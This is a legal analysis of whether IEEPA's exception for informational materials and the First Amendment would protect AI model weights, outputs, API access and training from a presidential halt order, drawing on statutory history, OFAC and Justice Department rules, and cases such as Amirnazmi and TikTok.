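# Whether free-speech limits on IEEPA would shield AI model weights, outputs and training from a US halt order

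## What would an order to halt AI under emergency economic powers involve?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 US law that allows the president to block or regulate economic dealings with a foreign element after declaring a national emergency. Most American sanctions rest on it. A halt order is a government order that stops the training, release or operation of AI models, and IEEPA is one of a handful of existing laws a president might try to use to issue one without waiting for Congress. Such an order would face two limits. IEEPA gives the president no power over the import and export of "information or informational materials", an exception often called the Berman Amendment, and the First Amendment protects freedom of speech against every federal law. How far either limit protects an AI company depends on what the order stops and which words of the statute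 the president relies on.

### How the statute works

Congress wrote IEEPA to limit how presidents used an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congressional Research Service, 2024). Lawmakers had extended that wartime act to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and presidents then used it for sanctions, gold controls and even tariffs. After committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA a year later. In practice, IEEPA has restrained presidents only modestly. By January 2024 they had declared 69 emergencies under it, and 39 were still in force, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

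Before using IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and declare a national emergency about it. The powers can be used only against that threat, so a new threat requires a new declaration. The foreign-source requirement matters for AI. A president worried that foreign hackers would misuse an American model, or that a foreign government would steal it, could point to a source abroad. The declaration would be much harder to draft if the president feared the model itself because its developers in California had lost control of it.

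The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using emergency economic powers, report immediately on the threat and the measures chosen, and report again every six months. These requirements don't allow Congress to block the order. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, both chambers must pass a joint resolution and then override the president's veto.

Once the emergency is declared, section 1702(a)(1)(B) lets the president investigate, block (while an investigation is pending), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings such as the acquisition, use, transfer, importation or exportation of property. The president may act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so an order can ban something outright or allow it only under licence. For most sanctions, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) grants the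 licences. A neighbouring clause covers foreign exchange and bank payments in which a foreigner has an interest, which would let the government restrict foreign customers' payments to an AI company as well as the service they buy. The president may take ownership of property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from the foreign persons, organisations or countries responsible. An ordinary IEEPA order could therefore freeze dealings in an American lab's model but could not make the government its owner.

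The verbs also apply only to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". A foreign customer's subscription easily meets that description, but a training run that an American company carries out in the United States, with its own money and for its own use, may not.

Penalties are heavy enough to make most companies obey first and litigate later. It is unlawful to violate an order, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause someone else's violation. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the regulatory text that CustomsMobile reproduces. The fixed sum is the statute's original $250,000 adjusted for inflation. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for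 Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. A large AI company has more to fear from the penalty based on transaction value, which could reach $100 million for a $50 million foreign contract. Wilful violators face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, if they are individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Companies that comply in good faith have a legal defence, which a cloud provider could use if it cut off a customer because of an order and the customer sued. If the order comes before a court, the government may show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees.

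### The tariff ruling of 2026

For almost fifty years the Supreme Court rarely had to decide how broadly to read the nine verbs. In 2025 President Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under IEEPA. He put duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese ones, citing drug trafficking, and then at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, citing trade deficits. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026 the Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

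All six justices in the majority joined the parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that interpret the statute's text. None of the nine verbs refers to duties. "Regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and the government could not name another statute in which it does. The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional.

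Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in also relying on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress before it exercises a power of extraordinary economic and political weight. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. Only the textual parts of Roberts's opinion are binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) points out.

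A government lawyer defending a halt order would find a lot to use in the ruling. Such an order would be a ban rather than a tax, and "prohibit" is on IEEPA's list of verbs. The majority described those verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Kagan counted 99 permitted actions by pairing nine verbs with eleven kinds of dealing, and she gave quotas and quarantines as examples of proper import regulation. An order forbidding an American lab to sell model access in a named country would look much like sanctions presidents have imposed for decades.

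The same opinion would count against an order that reached further into domestic work. The majority refused to give "regulate" its widest dictionary meaning, in part because IEEPA's other eight verbs would then be redundant. It also treated the fact that no earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA as "strong evidence" that there was none. That sentence had six votes, and a challenger could use the same reasoning against the first president to claim that IEEPA includes a power to stop American AI research.

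The government also could not easily rely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. In that 1981 case, the Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of legal claims against Iran, which carried out the agreement to free the American hostages. The justices acknowledged that IEEPA's terms did not cover the suspension, but they took the statute as a sign that Congress accepted broad executive action. The 2026 majority called the 1981 decision "exceedingly narrow".

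The major questions doctrine is harder to predict. It remains law under earlier cases, including one about emergency powers over student loans. But Roberts relied on Congress's exclusive power to tax in peacetime to explain why the foreign-affairs setting could not save the tariffs, and he set aside other powers that touch foreign affairs. A halt order that the president presented as national defence would involve those other powers. The Court also declined to define the full scope of the power to "regulate" imports, and it did not settle the government's claim that judges may not review a declaration of emergency.

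### Four things an order might stop

"Halting AI" can refer to quite different acts, and the law treats them differently.

An order might stop a developer from publishing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model. Once a developer posts the weights openly, anyone can download them, copy them and run the model without further help. No later order can recall every copy, so the government would have to act before the release.

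The order might instead stop a developer from sending weights to a particular recipient, such as a foreign partner or an overseas data centre. This kind of transfer is the closest to an ordinary export because it has a known sender, a known recipient and usually a contract. The government could block transfers to named recipients without restricting others.

A third possible target is API access, in which a user sends prompts to a model and receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. An order would require the provider to close accounts or refuse new customers. It could take effect within hours because the provider controls the servers.

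An order might instead stop training, the computation that produces the weights. It could forbid runs above a certain size, or forbid a company to rent the chips that a run needs. Training looks least like the movement of information, because there is no finished model to export yet and nobody has received an answer from it. But a foreign interest is also hardest to find at this stage.

### Who has considered IEEPA for AI

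The fullest early treatment was *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published in 2024 by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. The paper surveyed the laws that could support a system for tracking and licensing AI chips, the creation of advanced models and their spread. It concluded that no combination of existing laws would support a complete system, but listed IEEPA among the more promising ones. It also sketched a partial licensing scheme in which safety evaluations become a condition of doing business. American labs might have to pass an evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign companies might have to follow security rules before selling in the United States. The paper called it unclear whether IEEPA's exceptions for personal communications and informational materials would defeat such a scheme, and gave the transfer of weights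 overseas as an example of the uncertainty.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, were far more doubtful. Writing in May 2026, when the Trump administration was weighing a review system for new models, they asked whether the president could make American labs submit to one. They concluded that using IEEPA for this would require a "stretched" interpretation that courts would probably reject. They acknowledge that they dealt with IEEPA briefly, and they do not go through its clauses, so their article carries more weight as the judgement of two AI policy specialists than as a detailed legal argument. Their view is also compatible with LawAI's, because LawAI's examples all involve a sale across a border, where IEEPA is strongest, while Ball and Frazier considered a duty on domestic companies before any release, foreign or not.

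The US government has already used IEEPA in AI policy, though for something narrower than a halt. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI invoked it to make American cloud providers check who their foreign customers were. As LawAI recounts, the order relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which providers would report any foreign transaction that could lead to the training of a model capable of malicious cyber activity. The proposal covered training by foreigners who rent American computers, and it called for providers to identify customers and report transactions. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in 2025.

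Later measures are harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered or whether it relied on IEEPA. A separate order of June 2026 took two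 Anthropic models offline under export control law.

### Two separate limits

The informational-materials exception and the First Amendment both protect the flow of information, but they work in different ways. The exception limits the power Congress gave the president in IEEPA. If a transaction falls within the exception, and outside its carve-outs for certain export controls and espionage laws, IEEPA gives the president no power over it, however good the government's reasons. But Congress could narrow the exception, and the president could look for another law that has no such exception.

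The First Amendment limits every statute, including IEEPA, export control law and any AI law that Congress may pass, and Congress cannot remove that limit by ordinary legislation. Its protection is rarely absolute, however, and a strong enough justification can overcome it. A company fighting a halt order would invoke both the statutory and the constitutional limits. A judge would normally consider the statute first, since federal courts avoid unnecessary constitutional rulings.

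If a court did reach the Constitution, it would first ask whether the order restricts speech at all. A rule that touches only conduct or commerce needs little more than a rational purpose. Among rules that burden speech, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are bans or licence requirements that stop speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. LawAI raised the prior-restraint objection to two measures the government might take under export control law: forbidding a developer to release a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons, and requiring a licence to put certain weights on the internet. An IEEPA order that did either would face the same objection.

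Courts also ask whether a rule is content-based, meaning that it depends on what the speech conveys, or content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless. A content-based rule normally faces strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive way to achieve it. A content-neutral rule normally faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than that interest requires. The best-known version of this test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest, because the government had reasons unrelated to his message for wanting draft cards intact.

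It will sometimes be hard to tell whether a halt order is content-based or content-neutral. A ban on models that explain how to make a nerve agent is content-based, while a cap on the computing power that any training run may use appears to be neutral. But if officials defend the cap by pointing to what the finished model would tell people, a challenger will argue that the order was always about content.

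## What does the exception for informational materials say, and how have agencies narrowed it?

A court could decide a challenge to a halt order on the wording of the informational-materials exception, without reaching the constitutional questions. Congress wrote the exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994, after officials had used trade embargoes to control foreign books, films and art. The agencies that administer IEEPA have read the exception narrowly ever since, and officials drafting a halt order for AI could adopt the same readings.

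### Why Congress added the exception

The original IEEPA of 1977 protected letters, phone calls and other personal messages, but not publications. A House committee had deleted a clause protecting the "collection and dissemination of news" because it thought the First Amendment protected the press well enough. The Brennan Center (2020), a law and policy institute at New York University, recounted this history in a court brief opposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

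The committee's confidence is hard to explain, because embargoes on publications had already survived First Amendment challenges. In 1968 a federal appeals court upheld limits on importing books from China and North Vietnam, reasoning that the government wanted to keep dollars from hostile countries and burdened speech only incidentally. The Cuban embargo similarly required anyone importing Cuban books or films commercially to file reports and pay into a blocked account, which the seller could not draw on. Importers with an educational purpose needed approval from the Librarian of Congress or the National Science Foundation. In the 1980s officials also seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries.

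In February 1985 the American Bar Association endorsed the principle that the government should not ban imports of ideas and information whose circulation the First Amendment protects. Howard Berman, a Democratic congressman from California, put a version of that principle into the trade act of 1988. His amendment barred the president from using either IEEPA or the older Trading with the Enemy Act to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of publications, films, posters, records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche, tapes "or other informational materials".

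Congress left little explanation of those last three words. The most useful evidence is a House Foreign Affairs Committee report, which noted the bar association's principle and applied it "with equal force" to exports. In February 1989, OFAC supplied its own definition, which covered only information "recorded in tangible form" and excluded "intangible items, such as telecommunications transmissions". OFAC also kept control of transactions in works that did not yet exist. Within eighteen months, two federal judges had issued conflicting rulings on the new exception's scope.

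### Paintings and live television

In May 1989 customs agents searched the home and office of Ramon Cernuda, a Miami art dealer and museum director, and took about 200 paintings that they believed to be Cuban. In *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989), the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ordered the government to return them. The government conceded that the First Amendment protects art, but argued that the exception was narrower and that paintings are "merely aesthetic", not informational. Judge Kenneth Ryskamp disagreed. To show that paintings convey ideas, he cited Picasso's *Guernica* and a man who had bought a Cuban painting at a museum auction and set it on fire in "revulsion against Marxist-Leninist propaganda".

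Ryskamp accepted that OFAC's reading of the law deserved "great deference", but refused to defer. OFAC's letter declining to treat artworks as "publications" was beside the point, because nobody claimed they were. OFAC had also ignored Cernuda's requests for a licence while its director promised Cernuda's critics that he would work with them. Ryskamp concluded from the House report that Congress wrote the exception to keep the embargo laws from conflicting with the First Amendment. He limited his holding to paintings, and the government did not appeal.

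The other case, *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990), concerned the broadcast of the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana. The ABC television network had agreed to pay $8.7 million for exclusive live rights, of which $6.5 million would go to the Cuban organisers. OFAC refused a licence but offered ABC other ways to cover the event. ABC could pay into a blocked account, report on the Games without exclusive rights or royalties, or buy videotapes afterwards if it had not funded their production. ABC sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the government.

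Judge John Sprizzo found the phrase "other informational materials" ambiguous. Dictionaries define "material" as something physical, but also in a sense that includes ideas and data. The listed examples were all tangible, but the word "or" suggested that Congress wanted to broaden the list. Because the statute's history was also unclear, he applied *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), in which the Supreme Court required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and he never decided whether OFAC's reading was the best one.

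ABC also pointed out that the rules made little economic sense, since Cuba could collect royalties on a finished tape but not on a live broadcast. Sprizzo thought OFAC could rationally see payments for future works as more helpful to a hostile government than payments for existing ones. The embargo later achieved what the Treasury wanted when Cuba let ABC and CNN cover the Games without a rights fee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pan-Am Games* (1991).

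That reasoning would be awkward to apply to an American AI company. OFAC was trying to stop dollars from reaching Havana. When a foreign customer buys access to an American model, the money comes into the United States, and the government is worried about the information going out, which Congress wrote the exception to protect.

### What Congress corrected in 1994

Berman and his allies tried again in 1993 with the Free Trade in Ideas Act, which would have limited the president's powers under five statutes, including the export control law of the time (ProPublica, *Free Trade in Ideas Act of 1993*). The version Congress passed in 1994 rewrote the exception only in IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act. It also included a nonbinding statement that the president should not restrict travel or exchanges for informational, educational or cultural purposes (*Legislative History Berman Amendment*).

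Congress extended the exception from "informational materials" to "any information or informational materials" and added "regardless of format or medium of transmission". It also put "including but not limited to" before the list of examples, and added compact disks, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the list. Adding artworks settled the dispute in *Cernuda*, and including wire feeds, which reach newspapers electronically, contradicted OFAC's exclusion of telecommunications.

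House and Senate negotiators wrote in a conference report that the Treasury had "narrowly and restrictively interpreted the language in ways not originally intended", for example by limiting the type of information protected and the medium used to send it. They wanted the amendments to help transactions "incident to the flow of information", whatever its type or format, and specifically included information sent electronically. They also noted that parties normally have to make such deals before the information exists.

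That last remark seems to reject the rule under which ABC had lost. But the negotiators put it in the report, not the statute, and they also described the changes as "only intended to address some of those restrictive interpretations". OFAC dropped the tangible-form requirement from its definitions but kept the rule about works not yet created, and people have argued ever since over whether Congress allowed it to.

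### The current text, phrase by phrase

The exception has no waiver for serious emergencies. The Brennan Center points out that Congress did write one into a neighbouring exception, which protects donations of food and medicine unless the president determines that they would cause certain harms.

The words "directly or indirectly" bar the government from restricting information by regulating something else. If weights are information, an order forbidding hosting companies to serve an American lab's weights to foreigners would indirectly regulate their export, even if it mentioned only hosting contracts. Judges relied on this phrase when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, as Casey and colleagues recount. Almost any economic sanction makes some communication harder, so the phrase must have some limit, but Congress did not specify one.

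The next words protect "importation from any country" and "exportation to any country". An American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use does neither. But a challenger need not have carried anything across the border in person. Cernuda had bought paintings in the United States from a Belgian diplomat and from an American official who had been posted to Havana. The government argued that the embargo reached such resales because a domestic market would encourage illegal imports, but the court applied the exception anyway.

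The phrase "whether commercial or otherwise" means that charging money does not forfeit protection. In *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc.* (2003), a case before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a California promoter had bought the North American rights to three Iranian films. For two of them, he paid a $10,000 deposit and promised the owners half of the net profit. When he accused a television company of broadcasting the films without permission, the company argued that his contracts broke the Iran embargo, so he had no rights to enforce. The court held that the embargo did not forbid the paid import, the copyright registration or the assignment of exclusive rights. An AI developer's subscription fees would not by themselves take its product outside the exception.

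The exception applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", so it treats a downloaded file the same as a disk sent by post. This removes one of the simpler arguments against protecting model weights, but the file must still contain "information or informational materials".

What counts as information is the hardest question in the text. Lawyers usually read a general term in light of the specific examples around it, a principle called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). The government relied on it in *Cernuda*, and Ryskamp replied that a judge must also consider why Congress wrote the list. Since 1994 the principle has had less force here, because "any information" now comes before the examples and "including but not limited to" introduces them. It still has some force, because every listed item is something a person reads, looks at or listens to, and a court could reasonably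 expect an unlisted item to be similar in that respect.

A final sentence takes some exports back out of the exception, namely items under certain export controls and material covered by the espionage laws.

### Personal communications

IEEPA has a separate and older exception for personal communications, by post, telephone or any other means, that do not involve "a transfer of anything of value". This exception does not exclude material subject to export controls, which makes it attractive to anyone whose model falls under those controls.

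The exception for personal communications would fit most AI services poorly. A business that pays for API access transfers money and receives answers it considers worth the price. A person using a free chatbot has a better argument, but would have to persuade a judge that an exchange with a company's server is "personal" and that the answers have no value in the statutory sense. The exception more clearly protects people who write to each other about AI. An order under IEEPA could not stop an American researcher from sending a foreign colleague an unpaid email about training methods.

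### OFAC's limits

OFAC writes separate regulations for each sanctions programme, but many repeat the same three limits on the exception. The exception does not cover material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions"; the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing material; or marketing and business consulting, and services to produce, create or help create material.

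An American publisher may therefore buy a finished novel from an Iranian writer and print it. Without a licence, the publisher may not commission the novel, pay for a substantial rewrite or run the writer's marketing campaign. OFAC treats the finished work as information and the related labour as a service, which an embargo can prohibit. The work must be "fully created" by the date of the transaction, so a contract signed in January for a book finished in March falls outside the exception, even if the writer doesn't send the book until April.

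In September 2003 OFAC applied these limits to scientific publishing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes technical journals, had asked what its editors could do with papers by authors in embargoed countries. OFAC answered that reordering sentences, correcting grammar and replacing unsuitable words was a "prohibited service". Representative Berman, who wrote the exception, called this "patently absurd". In his *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC* (2004), he argued that the exception covers editing because editing is incidental to publication. He added that OFAC's position had endangered a book of poems by Iranian dissidents. A letter written ten years after the last amendment is weak evidence of what Congress meant, and Sprizzo had already discounted a similar letter from Berman in the ABC case, but it does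 show how far OFAC was willing to take the alteration rule. In December 2004 OFAC issued a general licence for ordinary publishing work, which permitted the editing without conceding that the statute had already protected it.

OFAC's limits on the exception do not apply automatically to every use of IEEPA. The Brennan Center noted that the 2020 regulations for sanctions on the International Criminal Court mentioned neither the exception nor the limits. The exception still applied because it is part of the statute, but in the Brennan Center's view the limits did not. Officials issuing an AI halt order would also have to choose whether to include the limits, and a careful drafter would include them.

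OFAC's Cuban definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Information and informational materials* (1995), excludes items subject to certain export controls, "including 'software' that is not 'publicly available'". The wording implies that OFAC regarded some publicly available software as informational material. That would help a developer that had already published its weights more than one that kept them private. OFAC has left out the reference to software in newer programmes. The Nicaraguan version, *Information or informational materials* (2019), for example, keeps the general exclusion for export-controlled items but doesn't mention software. Both definitions also cover artworks only if they fall under particular headings of the US tariff schedule, a condition that is not in IEEPA.

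### The Justice Department's definition

The Department of Justice, which gained a role under IEEPA through President Biden's February 2024 order on bulk personal data, reads the exception most narrowly. The resulting rule took effect in April 2025, according to NYU's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Foreign Access to Americans' Sensitive Data* (2025). It bans or restricts deals that would give China and other "countries of concern", or people and companies linked to them, access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans.

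Such a rule conflicts with the exception, because a dataset is information in the ordinary sense of the word. The department addressed this by defining "information or informational materials", in section 202.226 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as "limited to expressive material" and excluding data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". It then added OFAC's three limits. The exemption, in section 202.502, repeats most of the statute but omits "directly or indirectly".

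The definition comes with two examples. In one, an American company agrees to build a dataset to a foreign buyer's specifications, and the exception does not apply because the dataset did not exist at the time of the agreement. In the other, a company links records about the same people across several existing databases and sells the combined set, which counts as a substantive alteration. The department could have decided both cases under OFAC's older limits alone. Neither example shows how to tell expressive data from functional data, the distinction that matters most for model weights.

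In *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the preamble to its rule, the Department of Justice defended the restrictions mainly by describing the threat that countries of concern can compel companies and employees within their reach to hand over information. It gave examples of alleged theft through business relationships, including that of a former Tesla engineer accused of copying more than 300,000 files before joining a Chinese-backed rival. In another document on the rule, it cited a congressional commission's finding that China understands the value of data for AI.

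Companies and other commenters objected that the rule would force them to decrypt data, deter ordinary business with allies and put Chinese employees at an unfair disadvantage. The department replied that nothing in the rule requires decryption, that foreign ownership networks reach into allied countries, and that the restrictions depend on a person's legal exposure to a foreign government, not nationality. It refused to exempt cloud providers. In response to a commenter's question, it said the exemption for financial services would not cover a bank that gives a data scientist in a country of concern bulk financial records to develop an AI assistant.

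The Justice Department did, however, exclude metadata attached to expressive material from its final rule to protect expression. This includes the location stored in a digital photograph (Mayer Brown, 2025). Akin Gump's *DOJ Regulations Will Restrict Data Transactions to Address National Security Concerns* describes the test as whether the metadata is "ordinarily associated with, or reasonably necessary for" sending the material. Without this exclusion, officials could have blocked a photograph, which the statute explicitly protects, because of the coordinates in the file.

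The exception has no clause that lets officials weigh the value of information against its danger, so the department's security concerns, which may be well founded, do not help it interpret the exception.

The amendment's history offers a better defence of the definition. The 1994 conference report described the original exception as protecting information "that is protected under the First Amendment". If that was the purpose, data that expresses nothing might fall outside the exception. The listed examples support the same reading. But the same report criticised the Treasury for limiting "the type of information that is protected", and a rule that covers only expressive material does limit the type. Congress also added the words "any information" in the amendment that was meant to correct such limits.

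The government has also changed its position. In 1989 it told Ryskamp that paintings were expressive but not informational, and in 2025 it said that technical data is informational but not expressive. If both arguments were right, the exception would protect only material that is both informational and expressive, but Congress wrote neither requirement into the statute. The two departments also disagree today. In OFAC's definition for the Iran programme, the term "includes, but is not limited to" the listed items, and the definition doesn't require the material to be expressive.

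### How much weight the agency readings carry now

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. They can still consider an agency's view to the extent that its reasoning is persuasive, and a view that the agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has held consistently deserves more respect.

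As a result, *Capital Cities* loses most of its value to the government. Sprizzo relied on *Chevron* at the decisive step, and he interpreted the 1988 text, before Congress added "any information" and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". His was also a trial court ruling, so it never bound other courts.

The "fully created" rule has other support. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld it in a criminal case about software sold to Iran. That decision still binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, because *Loper Bright* left earlier holdings in place even where they had relied on *Chevron*. OFAC adopted the rule within months of the original exception and has kept it. The government can also argue that Congress knew about the rule in 1994 and did not expressly abolish it.

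A challenger could respond that Congress added news wire feeds to the list that year. A newspaper subscribes to a wire service before the reporters have written the stories, so a strict "fully created" rule would leave a listed example unprotected whenever the customer paid in advance. Congress probably did not intend that. A court might keep the rule for commissioned works, where the customer is mainly buying someone's labour, and reject it for services that deliver information as it is produced. The sale of AI answers has some features of both.

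The government also has an argument that most agencies lack, because section 1704 of IEEPA lets the president issue regulations, "including regulations prescribing definitions", that are necessary to exercise the statute's powers. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must respect a genuine delegation of authority to an agency, and government lawyers would say that section 1704 is one. Opponents would reply that section 1704 helps the president exercise powers that Congress granted, while the exception lists powers that Congress withheld. If officials could define "information" as they liked, they could eliminate the exception. The opponents' argument seems stronger, though a court might give agencies some discretion over marginal details.

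Judges have also traditionally deferred to the executive on foreign affairs, and *Loper Bright* did not address that tradition. Sprizzo relied on it as well as on *Chevron*. Recent decisions suggest that courts now defer less on what IEEPA's words mean. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit interpreted the statute's term "property" for itself in a case about cryptocurrency software, and held that OFAC had exceeded its authority. In the 2026 tariff case, six Supreme Court justices interpreted "regulate" against the president during trade negotiations with much of the world.

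The Justice Department's definition is more vulnerable to legal challenge than OFAC's rule. It appeared more than thirty years after the exception, conflicts with OFAC's wording and limits protection by type of information, a kind of limit the 1994 negotiators specifically criticised. It applies only to the data security programme. Officials could copy it into the regulations for an AI halt order, but they would then have to persuade a court that "any information" means only expressive information, and the court would not defer to their interpretation.

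## How have courts applied the exception to software and online platforms?

The court rulings closest to AI concern a chemical-planning program sold to Iran, the video app TikTok, and a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. TikTok and its users persuaded two judges that the informational-materials exception protected them. People who supplied software or know-how to sanctioned customers have not yet won with that argument, though one awaits a second trial. An AI service resembles both kinds of business, because it delivers text and images to a mass audience and also does custom work for each customer.

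### Custom software for Iran

Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold a program called ChemPlan. It combined a database of chemical processes, partly public and partly his own analysis, with a planning tool that let customers change the inputs and see how a project's costs would change. In 1997 Iran's state-owned petrochemical company bought a subscription for $64,000, and a year later it paid $18,000 for an update. In 2008 the company signed a new licence for $270,000, and Amirnazmi also agreed to supply technology for chemical plants in Iran.

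A federal jury in Pennsylvania convicted Amirnazmi of violating the Iran embargo, committing bank fraud and lying to officials, and he received a four-year prison sentence. Judge Anthony Scirica wrote the Third Circuit opinion upholding the convictions in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011).

Two of the counts depended on whether the exception covered ChemPlan. Both sides had left that question to the jury, and the prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception did not apply. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict. They may have thought that ChemPlan was not information, or that it was not yet "fully created" when the Iranians bought it, as OFAC's rule required it to be. Scirica needed only one sound basis for the verdict, and he chose the "fully created" rule. He assumed without deciding that ChemPlan could count as informational material, though he said in a footnote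 that OFAC had consistently distinguished software from other such material.

Amirnazmi argued that OFAC had no authority to add the rule to the statute. Scirica applied *Chevron*, so he asked only whether the rule was a permissible reading of the statute. Because Congress had left the rule alone when it rewrote the exception in 1994, he inferred that Congress had accepted it.

He also thought the rule made sense. In his view, Congress mainly wanted to protect information that already existed, not works that nobody would produce without American money or, for exports, without money from the embargoed country. That reasoning would help an American AI lab defend its finished model, which would exist whether or not anyone in Iran subscribed. It would help less with the model's answers, since the model produces each one only when a customer asks.

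OFAC's own rule has an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines, even though readers pay before the future issues are written. To explain the difference, Scirica said that OFAC could not restrict standardised material that circulates widely, but could restrict "custom-made materials crafted to suit the unique specifications of a particular purchaser".

The evidence that ChemPlan was custom-made was mixed. A computer technician testified that Amirnazmi tailored each package to the customer's industry, and Amirnazmi had offered the Iranians several ways to adapt it to their needs. The trial judge also relied on users' ability to enter their own data and generate customised reports. When a seller rewrites a program for one buyer, part of the program does not exist at the time of the order, whereas a buyer who types new prices into a finished program creates only a new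 report, as with a spreadsheet. Scirica mentioned both the tailoring and the program's "dynamism", but he did not decide whether an interactive program would fail the test if every customer received the same copy. Most AI subscribers are in that position, because they use the same model and receive different answers.

OFAC's guidance on databases offers a partial answer. In February 2003 the agency said that a search function was exempt if it only searched and sorted exempt information. That December it distinguished supplying basic information from services "beyond the mere dissemination of information in-being". Like most AI models, ChemPlan calculated results that were not in the database, so Scirica thought it probably went beyond dissemination.

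Amirnazmi also argued that the rule was too vague to support a criminal conviction because nobody could tell when a work was "fully created". The court rejected this because prosecutors had to prove that he knew he was breaking the law, and because he could have asked OFAC for guidance. He did call its hotline, but only the day after customs officers questioned him for a second time, and he never explained what ChemPlan could do. An AI company would be much harder to prosecute if it fully described its service to OFAC, asked for a ruling before selling it, and followed the answer.

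The decision is the government's best precedent on the exception, but it left much undecided. Amirnazmi said expressly that he was not making a First Amendment argument, so the court did not consider whether the "fully created" rule was constitutional. The judges also had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and the facts were unusually bad for the defence. Amirnazmi had met Iran's president, asked for help in returning to serve the country, and told customs officers he had travelled to Iran to visit his elderly mother.

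### The ban on TikTok's business partners

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, an app with more than 100 million American users and a Chinese owner, ByteDance. He warned in his order that the Chinese government might obtain Americans' data through the app and use the app to spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then issued five prohibitions. App stores could not distribute TikTok or its updates after September 27. From November 12, companies could not host the app, speed up delivery of its content, carry its traffic under direct contracts, or use its code in other software.

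Commerce said the prohibitions applied only to "business-to-business transactions", and it exempted exchanges of information between users. None of the prohibitions mentioned videos or forbade anyone to post them. An order to halt an AI service could likewise leave users free to write whatever they liked to a model while forbidding cloud companies to run the model for them.

TikTok sued in Washington, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to begin (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, 2020). He took the threat from China seriously, as a commentary in Lawfare observed, but concluded that IEEPA's terms did not let the president use the law against this kind of company.

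Three people who made money from their TikTok videos had brought their own case in Pennsylvania. Each had at least 1.8 million followers, and one earned $5,000 to $10,000 per video. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled for them in *Marland v. Trump* (2020) and blocked the November prohibitions nationwide. In December, Nichols, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, issued a longer opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) that blocked all five prohibitions.

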